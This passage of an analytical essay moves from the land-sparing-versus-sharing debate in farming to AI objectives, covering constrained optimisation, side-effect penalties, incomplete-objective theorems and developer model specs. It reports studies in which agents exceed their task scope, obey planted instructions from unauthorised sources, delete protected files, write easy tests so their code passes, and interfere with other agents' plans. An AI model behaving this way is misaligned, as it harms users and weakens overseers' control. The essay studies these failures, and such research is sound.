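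Beillouin and colleagues first questioned the premise that helping wildlife on farms lowers yields. They cited evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, including an analysis of 43 papers on diversified farming that several of them had co-written. Balmford and colleagues replied that this analysis covered only species on farmland, and that yields and biodiversity rose together only when biodiversity was measured as the number of species or how evenly individuals were spread among them. They added that its most common result was more biodiversity and a lower yield. That last point is hard to dismiss because it comes from the critics' own data. Still, there are exceptions, and the most common result need not matter to a farmer who can use one of them.

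The critics argued that the January article had underestimated rebound. Balmford and colleagues agreed that rebound is widespread but said it is rarely large enough to expand the farmed area. They added that it probably shrinks at larger scales, because extra output in one region reduces production in others. Both sides therefore expect some of the saved land to be lost again but disagree about how much.

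The critics also said that spared land needs legal protection, the involvement of local people and a place in a connected network of habitats. In their reply, Balmford and colleagues accepted the first two points but did not mention the network, so they did not answer the sharing side's best ecological argument, which is about isolated reserves. They agreed with the critics that every biome needs conservation, but added that rich countries that support wildlife on their farms must also keep up their food production.

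Beillouin and colleagues see the loss of crop varieties and livestock breeds as inherent to intensive farming. Balmford and colleagues reply that crop rotations and mixed cropping can raise both yields and diversity, and that high yields elsewhere could free land for growing old, low-yielding varieties.

The argument about justice was mostly about genetically modified crops. The critics said that these crops had failed to improve food security in Africa, had given mixed results in India and had reduced farmers' control over their seed. Balmford and colleagues answered that most African countries have never approved a modified food crop, so nobody can know whether one would help, and they cited an econometric study in which insect-resistant cotton raised yields and smallholders' welfare in India. They shared the worry about dependence on large companies but concluded instead that public bodies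 should develop suitable varieties themselves. They did not discuss Burkina Faso, which the critics said had banned its modified cotton because it performed badly. They also did not respond to the more general point that capital-intensive farming favours big firms and can push smallholders off their land.

*Beyond yields: Smallholders' realities matter for biodiversity* (Baudron, 2026), a critique that appeared too late for the August reply to address, concerns smallholders in sub-Saharan Africa, who have to manage scarce labour, limit risk, eat a varied diet and bring in a steady harvest from season to season. Many of them would lose money by maximising yield. Intensification also tends to reduce the natural pest control and soil fertility that farmers who buy few inputs depend on. Baudron expects programmes that favour regions where yields are already high to miss the people who lack food.

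If Baudron is right about the economics, land sparing in these places fails at its first step, because farmers won't raise their yields. But growing demand would still create pressure to clear land, which is why Balmford and colleagues want higher yields there. Smallholders can also help protect habitat. Pratzer, Meyfroidt and colleagues (2026), in *Commodity frontiers expand more slowly into tropical forests*, studied nearly a million square kilometres in two deforestation hotspots and found that forest disappeared more slowly where forest-dwelling smallholders were present. They recommend securing these smallholders' land rights, a measure either side of the debate could adopt.

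### Optimising the whole landscape

Butsic and Kuemmerle (2015), in *Using optimization methods to align food production and biodiversity conservation*, reject the question that both sides are trying to answer. They call it misguided to count how many species do better under each strategy and then manage the landscape for the majority, because sparing land for the species that benefit from it does not protect the rest. They instead set a minimum population for every species and look for the landscape that produces the most food within those limits.

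The region from the earlier examples needs an average yield of 2 tonnes per hectare. Species A has a density of 100 in natural habitat, 30 on land yielding 2 tonnes per hectare and 5 on land yielding 8 tonnes. Species D likes light disturbance, and its densities on the same three types of land are 20, 100 and 0. In the mixed landscape, 45 percent of the land is natural habitat, 40 percent yields 2 tonnes per hectare and 15 percent yields 8 tonnes.

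| | Sharing | Sparing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of species A | 30 | 76 | 58 |
| Population of species D | 100 | 15 | 49 |

If every species must keep at least 40 percent of its highest possible population, sharing leaves too few of species A and sparing too few of species D. Only the mixed landscape meets this requirement, and that would still be true if ninety-nine species resembled A and one resembled D.

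Butsic, Kuemmerle and colleagues, in *Aligning biodiversity conservation and agricultural production in heterogeneous landscapes*, ran a fuller version on a simulated grid of 100 parcels. Their program solves

maximise r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r₁₀₀x₁₀₀, with nⱼ at or above 40 percent for every species j

where rₖ is the most that parcel k can produce, xₖ is how intensively farmers use it, from 0 to 1, and nⱼ is the population of species j as a share of a reference population. They let the parcels differ in how much food they could grow and in how many animals they could hold.

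The program reproduced the familiar results for convex and concave curves when all the parcels were alike, but pure strategies were rarely best when the parcels differed. With a realistic mixture of steppe birds, pure sparing could not meet the 40 percent minimum, because some of the birds need lightly farmed land. Forcing every varied landscape into pure sharing reduced the harvest by 24 percent on average.

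The harm done by growing a tonne of food depends on where it grows. Suppose a valley field can grow 8 tonnes and would hold 100 animals if left wild, while a hill field can grow 4 tonnes and would hold 20. To get 8 tonnes, a planner can farm one valley field and lose 100 animals, or farm two hill fields and lose 40. Farming the hills takes twice the area but loses less than half as many animals. In another district, each hill field might hold 80 animals, so farming two would lose 160 and the planner should farm the valley instead. A fixed rule such as "farm the best soil hard" or "farm everything gently" will therefore be wrong in one of these districts. The farmer can't correct it by studying the valley field, because that field is identical in both districts and only the hills differ.

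The same reasoning explains an exception. If land that is twice as good for crops is also twice as good for wildlife, the number of animals lost per tonne of crops is the same everywhere. In that case, the simulations again gave the same strategies as for a uniform landscape.

Much of the case for mixing depends on the reference population. The figures above measure each species against its highest possible population, wherever that occurs. If the reference is instead the population in natural habitat, species D needs only 8 (40 percent of 20), so it passes under sparing, where it has 15. The simulations shifted the same way, from requiring at least 37 percent of the parcels to be farmed at medium intensity for the steppe birds to favoring a landscape close to pure sparing. Butsic and colleagues think either reference can be justified, and that the highest possible population makes more sense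 where people want to keep farmland wildlife.

The simulations also leave out the two ecological arguments for sharing, because they assume that animals do not move between parcels and that wildlife has no effect on yields. If they included movement, the right use of a parcel would depend on its neighbours as well as on its own soil and wildlife. *Biodiversity conservation through land sparing or sharing* (2026), a review of 96 papers, found that 67 percent of multi-scale studies recommended combining the two strategies, whereas single-scale studies more often recommended sparing (42 percent). It also found seven definitions of sharing and five of sparing, so some of these papers may disagree only about terms. Kremen notes, for instance, that some authors call a restored field margin sparing and others call it sharing.

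### Where the comparison stops

A dispute over the 2018 article by Kremen and Merenlender shows how much a comparison of farming systems depends on where the analyst draws each system's boundary. A diagram in the article rates a monoculture and a mixed landscape on ten measures, including crop production, soil health and biodiversity. The mixed landscape does well on nearly all of them, the monoculture only on crop production. Linus Blomqvist, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Magical thinking won't help us reconcile biodiversity and food production*, objected that the boundaries were "gerrymandered". The mixed system includes riverside forest and rangeland as well as crops, while the monoculture appears to be only the field. High yields help wildlife by leaving room for habitat elsewhere, which the diagram doesn't include.

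Kremen and Merenlender replied that the diagram was conceptual and compared equal areas of working land. They left out protected areas, and any land that intensive farming might spare, because they were not trying to settle the debate between sparing and sharing. They also doubted that intensive farming spares land, since that depends on markets and policy.

In an invented example, a mixed landscape of 100 hectares has 40 hectares of varied crops, which yield 5 tonnes and hold 20 animals per hectare. It also has 30 hectares of managed forest with 80 animals per hectare and 30 hectares of rangeland with 60 animals per hectare. In total, the landscape produces 200 tonnes of crops, some timber and some beef, and it holds 5,000 animals. By comparison, a monoculture yields 8 tonnes and holds 5 animals per hectare, and wild forest holds 100 animals per hectare.

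| What the 100 hectares on the monoculture side contain | Animals there | Animals in the mixed landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Monoculture only | 500 | 5,000 |
| 25 ha of monoculture (the same 200 tonnes) and 75 ha of wild forest | 7,625 | 5,000 |
| 25 ha of monoculture, the same managed forest and rangeland, and 15 ha of wild forest | 5,825 | 5,000 |
| As in the row above, but someone ploughs the wild forest | 4,400 | 5,000 |

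The leading system changes twice from row to row, although each field's yield and wildlife density stay the same. The top row matches the diagram and fairly describes what a hundred hectares of each kind of land provides. It isn't a sufficient basis for choosing a system, because the monoculture in that row grows four times as much food. The second row follows from Blomqvist's objection but leaves out the timber and beef. The third row adds them back, and the last allows for Kremen and Merenlender's doubt about whether the spared forest survives.

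Analyses on either side can leave out relevant facts. Blomqvist notes that organic farms import nitrogen from intensive livestock operations, so the usual estimates of how much extra land organic farms need omit the land required to supply that nitrogen. Kremen finds a similar problem in an Argentine study which suggested that intensive soy production might spare the most land. The study calculated how much meat the soy could produce and compared this with beef from local pastures. But the soy feeds pigs in other countries, and the Argentine growers who decide how to use the land do not earn the profits from the pork.

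## The case for narrow AI objectives with constraints

The dispute over Kremen and Merenlender's diagram was about where to draw boundaries around existing farming systems, whereas a developer has to draw the boundary before an AI system starts work. Those who favour a narrow objective reward the system for its own task, then list the harms it must keep within limits. In the standard mathematics for this approach, a limit and a penalty are more alike than they look.

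### A limit and its price

A Markov decision process is a model of a system that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. What happens next depends only on the current situation and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds running totals of costs, such as water drawn from a river, with a ceiling on each. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π, Cₖ(π) for the expected total of cost k, and dₖ for its ceiling. The system's problem is then to

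maximise J(π), with Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every cost k

To solve it, attach a price λₖ, zero or higher, to each cost and write the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₘ(Cₘ(π) − dₘ)

Suppose the developer picks a policy, and an opponent then picks nonnegative multipliers λₖ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks limit k, the bracket for k is positive, and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λₖ. If the policy keeps within every limit, the opponent sets λₖ to zero for any limit with room to spare, and L equals J. A developer who wants the highest L will therefore choose the policy with the highest J among those that respect every limit, which solves the original problem.

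For this kind of problem, the order of play doesn't change the result, provided some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The opponent can therefore set the penalty weights λ₁, …, λₘ first. The terms containing the ceilings are then constants, so the system only has to maximise J(π) − λ₁C₁(π) − … − λₘCₘ(π), an ordinary reward with penalties. Economists call the right λₖ the shadow price of limit k, which is the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise if that limit were loosened slightly.

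Suppose w units of irrigation add 20w − w² to the value of a harvest. Without a ceiling, the system uses 10 units and adds 100. With a ceiling of 6 units, it adds 84. The Lagrangian is 20w − w² − λ(w − 6), and its slope in w is 20 − 2w − λ. Setting the slope to zero at w = 6 gives a shadow price, λ, of 8. If we replace the ceiling with a charge of 8 per unit, the system maximises 12w − w² and again uses 6 units, so an observer couldn't tell from its water use which instruction it had.

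Whoever chose the ceiling has therefore valued a unit of water left in the river at about 8, perhaps without noticing. Setting a limit requires the same trade-off between wheat and skylarks as a wide objective does, but nobody has to write the number down. The two remaining disputes are over who sets these values and whether the list of harms is complete.

Limits and penalties lead to different results when conditions change. In a dry year, irrigation might add 28w − w². The limit still holds water use at 6, and its shadow price doubles to 16. A fixed penalty of 8 per unit lets water use rise to 10. A limit suits a river that dies below a certain flow, while a penalty suits one where each lost litre does about the same harm.

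The formal limit also covers only an expected total. A system that draws 60 units of water in one year out of ten, and none in the others, meets an average limit of 6 units a year but may still empty the river. Developers who want the limit to hold every year have to specify that. A penalty also can't always reproduce a limit when the system has only a few fixed options. Suppose one irrigation plan uses 2 units and adds 30 to the system's score, and the only other plan uses 10 units and adds 100. The best way to average 6 units is to use each plan half the time. The shadow price is 8.75 per unit, but with that penalty both plans score 12.5, so a system facing only the penalty might choose the 10-unit plan every year.

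Researchers sometimes blur constraints and penalties. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of constrained optimisation for AI agents, but it defines the agent's problem as the reward of each action minus its side effects, which is a penalty. The method also includes a true constraint, because it halts the agent if every candidate output breaks the safety rules.

### Why keep the objective narrow

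The most practical reason to give an AI system a narrow objective is that people can check the results of a bounded task. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each with limits on its task, resources and time, instead of one agent pursuing its goals across the world. On this model, a service that designs an irrigation system stops once it delivers the design, and an engineer or a separate service can inspect the design before anyone builds it.

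*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits the time over which a system learns from results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a long task strengthens every step that led to it, including steps whose purpose no human understood. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who judges whether the step looks like a good idea. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write easy tests that its code could pass, and MONA avoided this. However, the system can't learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. MONA also moves the question of scope from the system to the overseer rather than settling it, because the overseer can approve or reject a step for any reason, including its effect on the neighbours.

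Advocates also argue that an AI system lacks both the knowledge and the authority to weigh everyone's interests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes both points. An assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its work afterwards or what safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI also describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

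The argument about knowledge is strong for displaced effects, since a farm system can't observe them. More data could weaken this argument over time, but no amount of data would give the system a mandate.

The remaining worry is damage, because a small error in a reward function can ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which the function rewards an agent slightly for reaching a useful intermediate state, as well as for reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the agent then needs a thousand steps to get back into position. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. If the intermediate state earns 5 per step, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever.

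An objective for a whole region would contain many proxies, such as the number of hedges, because designers can count hedges more easily than breeding skylarks. A badly chosen proxy in an objective for one field would ruin only that field. But this argument depends on how far the system can act as well as on what its objective counts.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine a few fixed limits with a wider duty of care, rather than asking for a purely narrow objective. Neither asks its models to improve the world on their own initiative.

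OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It centers on a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules at the top, most of which are prohibitions. People can change the defaults, which rank lower. In the constrained problem, the hard rules correspond to ceilings. The guidance on side effects works more like a set of penalties. OpenAI lists considerations, such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the task, and expects a model to weigh them against finishing quickly and well.

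On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models now take more consequential actions, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

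This goes further than the discussion of risk in OpenAI (2025), an earlier edition of the Spec. That edition presents controlling side effects as a way to reduce the impact of the model's own errors, along with expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. The newer wording could in principle cover the ploughing of pasture overseas if a model could foresee it, but OpenAI's account of how little information a model has suggests that it seldom could.

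The October revision also let users explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found that OpenAI had moved the rule from the root level, where only OpenAI has authority, to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports the opinion of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that users could already do much the same, so the practical difference may be small.

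Other changes tighten the limits. Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. They should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. In OpenAI's view, a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what a person really wants or what society should choose. The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it should leave the decision to the user.

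Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. The constitution also contains a short list of hard constraints, which Claude must never weigh against other considerations. These restrict only Claude's own actions. For instance, Claude must never help with a biological weapons attack, but the constraint doesn't give it a general duty to stop such attacks. The constraints therefore can't conflict, because Claude can satisfy all of them at once by refusing.

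Outside those constraints, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh benefits against drawbacks, including harm to third parties. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. Anthropic also distinguishes between not causing harm and stepping in to prevent harm that nobody asked Claude to address, and it puts many limits on stepping in.

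One of Anthropic's factors is counterfactual impact, meaning how much Claude's help adds to what people could freely get elsewhere. This is similar to the reasoning behind leakage, since a refusal prevents little harm if the person can find the same information with a quick search. But Claude can often judge whether information is easy to find, which is much simpler than forecasting how distant growers will respond to a price.

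### Attributes left out of the objective

The main objection to narrow objectives is that nobody can list every harm in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this objection as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In one model, the world has L attributes, and a person prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the world can't have more of everything, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The machine then keeps changing the world until it can't raise that objective any further.

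If the process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the machine could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the floor is a disaster only if the floor is intolerable, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. The theorem concerns the set of possible states that are at least as good as a chosen standard. If that set is closed and bounded for every standard, then pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the standard. In such a world, the machine will eventually do no better than the standard, however low, if the floor of at least one missing attribute is low enough. The theorem also shows that if the world lacks this property, then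 for some objectives harm is not guaranteed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system to illustrate the problem. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement, so the system raises them by lowering diversity and well-being by equal amounts.

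| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the objective counts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works for the first part of the run, and true value rises to the highest level possible. A team that checked its results at that point would find real benefits. All the damage comes afterwards, while the score the team is watching continues to improve.

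In this model, a constraint raises the floor of one attribute. If a rule keeps diversity at 5 or above, true value ends at about 17.2, which is higher than at the start, even though well-being still falls to zero because no rule protects it. An incomplete list of constraints can therefore be worth having, but the theorem also covers worlds where an unprotected attribute can fall so far that gains elsewhere never make up for it. Yao's planner had a milder version of this problem, as it sprawled despite its waterside rule.

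The theorem applies whenever an objective omits even one attribute that matters, so it is not a reason to prefer wide objectives to narrow ones. An objective that covers ninety-nine of a hundred attributes is as vulnerable in the long run as one that covers two. The damage comes from optimising a fixed, incomplete objective to its limit. Drexler's services avoid this if they stop early enough, as the content system would have if it had stopped halfway. A harvest system that runs every farm in a district for decades with the same reward is much closer to what the theorem describes.

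Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several remedies, which also assume that values and resource limits are smooth and that gains diminish. The simplest is for the machine to keep every attribute its objective omits at its current level, so that any gain in the objective is a true gain. They admit that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown, although penalties for side effects are one attempt at it. It is even harder in an open system, because the machine can't keep a distant pasture unchanged when other people decide whether to plough it.

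Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the machine can waste resources. Such a machine might destroy a great deal of diversity for slightly more revenue, so the only safe plan would be to switch it off at once. If the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up one attribute only to gain another, the person can make progress by always setting the objective to the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and not interfere with the revisions.

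Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, the person names the attributes that add the most and the least value for the resources they use, and the machine holds everything else fixed. In the example, the person could first name revenue and diversity. The machine trades one for the other until both are at 5, which raises true value from 16 to 18. Naming engagement and well-being next raises it to 20. The machine never needs an objective with more than two terms, but the person supervising it must instead see the state of all four attributes and know what each is worth.

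### Whether agents keep to their limits

Even a complete set of constraints helps only if systems obey it. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) use a benchmark called BACKDROP to test a simple constraint, that an agent should not change anything in an application it doesn't need for its task. They gave 16 models everyday tasks in a simulated set of nine applications, such as email and payments. The agents could reach every application, so only the user's request indicated which ones were in scope. Agents were allowed to read or log in to the others, but any attempt to change something there counted as a violation.

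Lia and Roy Dipta planted text that agents might come across, asking for a change in an application outside the task. Agents broke the boundary in 24.5 percent of runs, up from 0.5 percent without the planted text, and the share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task rose from 1.5 to 25.2 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6 percent of tasks without the planted text and 53.2 percent with it, while GPT-6 Astra fell from 90.8 to 65.2 percent. Weaker models lost less. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, for example, fell from 39.8 to 38.9 percent. Stronger agents also came across more of the planted text, which may explain part of the difference.

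These results support the claim that people can check whether an agent obeys narrow limits. Software used databases and logs of the agents' actions to find the violations, classified 21 control runs correctly, and agreed with two AI judges at least 95 percent of the time. Scoring an agent on its effect on the wider economy would be much harder.

These results are less reassuring about obedience, but they don't show what happens when a limit gets in the way of the task. Staying within the limit didn't hinder these agents, so its shadow price was zero. The agents broke it because a stray piece of text persuaded them that something else was part of the task. They were even worse at recognising who may change the task. When several such hazards were present at once, agents that read an instruction from someone without authority over the task obeyed it, against the user's wishes, in 46.2 percent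 of runs.

Wan and colleagues study cases where a limit does reduce how well a system can meet its objective. They build on earlier experiments in which an agent running on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task, and GPT-4's tweets became more toxic as it tried to raise engagement. Nobody had attacked these systems or asked them to cause harm. In the new tests, with simulated tools and repeated feedback, four unprotected models behaved unsafely in about 22 to 33 percent of cases. Toxicity grew in more than half of the runs in which the models tried to improve a tweet.

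Because users can't list every safety requirement, the proposed remedy has the model first draft three to five constraints of its own, such as leaving protected files alone, and then search for actions that satisfy them. With this method, unsafe behaviour fell to between 4 and 7 percent, and helpfulness ratings changed little. But a model that writes its own constraints also decides whose interests they protect, so the problem of mandate returns on a smaller scale.

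That is a large improvement, but it probably overstates the method's benefit, because GPT-4o helped choose the safest actions and the closely related GPT-4 graded them. All four models are also well behind those of late 2026. On GPT-3.5, a plain instruction to put safety ahead of performance reduced unsafe behaviour just as much as the longer method and scored higher for helpfulness. On the other three models, it left more than twice as much unsafe behaviour as the longer method.

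## The case for AI objectives that count effects on others

Advocates of wider objectives want damage to lower a system's score even when no constraint covers it. Their argument comes from the economics of externalities. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) builds on a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Dario Amodei and colleagues that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding externalities, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. On this view, an objective should count an effect because someone else bears it.

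A reward for finishing the task can miss effects on others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. In 15.2 percent of runs, the model did something nobody had authorised, such as changing the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous. The model also made an unauthorised change in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and a reward for success alone would have given those runs full marks.

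### Penalties for closing off options

The earliest general methods measure how many possibilities a system has closed off, without asking who minds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system a total reward of

r(s, a) − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the present state s has moved from a baseline state s′, and β is a weight. A robot told to make an omelette should accept the penalty for breaking eggs. A robot told to cross a room should walk around the vase, because breaking it saves only a few steps. A constraint against all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too.

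For d they propose relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = the average, over every possible state x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the system can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose a farm has two wet corners and draining either is permanent. The system can reach all four possible states from the undrained farm. After it drains one corner it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5, and after it drains both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the system can return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so it gives a system that has drained one corner no reason to spare the other.

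Relative reachability improves on this, but each corner lost adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before (0.5, 0.25, 0.125), so a farm with many wet corners could still lose most of them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with human feedback.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the system's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and the reward becomes

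R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest score the system could expect on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the farm system could score 10 at growing wheat and 10 at growing reeds after doing nothing, but 14 and 4 after draining a corner. The changes, 4 and 6 in size, add up to 10, which is half of the original total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for draining is about 0.34.

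The formula penalises the gain in wheat as well as the loss of reeds. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains because a system that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about. In small simulated grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects.

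A third method, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, adds a bonus for what the system could still do next:

bonus = β × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the system could do that task starting from state s. The system receives the full bonus when its current task ends and a small fraction of it at each earlier step.

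Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, explain why such a bonus makes sense. Suppose the system doesn't know its true objective but has a probability p of learning it at each step. Until then, its best plan is to maximise (1 − p) times the reward it expects now, plus p times how well it expects to be able to pursue the true objective, whatever that turns out to be. But they warn that a system that keeps its own options open may prevent people from correcting it.

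### The baseline problem

All these methods compare the world with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline gives a system reasons to resist changes that people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Suppose half of all future tasks need the dish, and each task the system can still do has a value of 0.9. The bonus (leaving out β) is then 0.45 if the customer eats the sushi, but 0.9 if the system takes the dish off the belt first, which the simulated agent did every time.

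The remedy is to simulate a copy of the system that does nothing, and to replace Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), where s′ is the state the copy ends in. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the dish now adds nothing to the bonus. The bonus is 0.45 in either case, and the agent left the sushi alone. A system managing real land without this remedy might block a neighbour's plan to reflood a meadow just because the flood would rule out uses of the field.

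There are several ways to define doing nothing, and each can fail.

| Baseline | How it can fail | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The system stops changes that others make | It takes the customer's sushi |
| The world if the system had never acted | The system undoes its own good work | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back |
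| The world if the system had skipped only its latest action | The system ignores harm it has already set in motion | It opens a door and leaves it open, and the wind breaks a vase |

Turner and colleagues chose the last of these in 2019 and looked several steps ahead to catch delayed harm. Their full method passed all five of their tests, while every variant they tried failed at least one. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that looking ahead doesn't solve the problem of the door. The system is penalized when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty, so they recommend comparing with a world in which the system never acted. If a system has run a farm for ten years, a human would presumably have run it in that world, and someone would have to guess what that person would have done.

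These experiments used grids of a few squares. The exact version of the future-task method caused no side effects there, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An approximate version left about one of the three boxes stuck, whereas an agent without the bonus left all three stuck. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, without reducing task performance.

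A more basic limitation is that these methods measure only what the system itself could still do. They protect the wet corner because the system might need it for another goal. If someone else loses a pasture that the system could never have used, the system's options are unchanged and it receives no penalty.

### Counting what other people stand to gain or lose

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace the system's own options with other people's prospects. When the system finishes in state s, its reward is

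α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s)

where r₁ is its own reward, γ discounts the future, and each V is a guess at how well others will do from the state the system leaves behind, with probability P(V). The weights α₁ and α₂, which they call caring coefficients, set how much the system's own reward counts against everyone else's.

In the main test with two agents acting at once, both agents need the only key to a factory. An agent loses a point at each step, and one that never gets the key loses about 100 points. One agent follows a fixed routine. The other learns using a version of the formula that fixes α₁ at 1 and adds α₂ times the first agent's reward at each step.

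| α₂ | Learning agent | Other agent | Total | What the learning agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other agent go first |

The learning agent loses 1 point by returning the key but spares the other agent a loss of 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once α₂, the weight on others, exceeds 1/90. This is the most persuasive result for advocates of considerate objectives, because a tiny weight removes most of the harm. Raising the weight above 1 only shifts a loss of 8 points from one agent to the other. In a related test where the agents took turns, a high weight reduced the total score, because the first agent hauled materials that the second could have fetched while losing no more points.

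Choosing the weights becomes harder when people's interests conflict. In another example, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the acting agent gives the gardener no weight, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because each trespass counts as a loss of 200. The fence forces a third agent to take the longer path. At equal weights, building the fence would lose more points than the trespass it prevents.

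Agreeing on weights does not settle how to combine people's interests. When an agent had to leave a doll somewhere for others to play with, it left the doll close to most of them if it maximised the sum of expected returns. If it considered only the worst-off agent, it chose the spot that made the longest walk to the doll as short as possible. If it was penalised for making anyone worse off but got no credit for making anyone better off, it left the doll where it was.

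Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, note that the trade-off is especially hard when the task and its side effects are measured in different units, such as tonnes and skylarks. They describe a method in which the user chooses how much performance to give up. For instance, the system might accept a harvest up to 5 percent below the best possible and do as little harm as it can within that limit. An owner may find it easier to choose this percentage than to say how much harvest a skylark is worth, though the choice implies an answer, just as a water limit does. They advise against the method for dangerous side effects, because it puts the task first. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty like Turner's to language-model agents and automatically adjust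 its weight until bad outcomes occur at a rate the user has chosen.

The system also needs estimates of what other people value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that it already has these estimates, as the probabilities P(V), and suggest that developers could obtain them by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. They acknowledge that if the estimates are wrong, developers may believe a system is improving people's lives when it isn't. Attainable utility preservation doesn't need these estimates because it uses random goals, but this means it can't identify a side effect that everyone likes.

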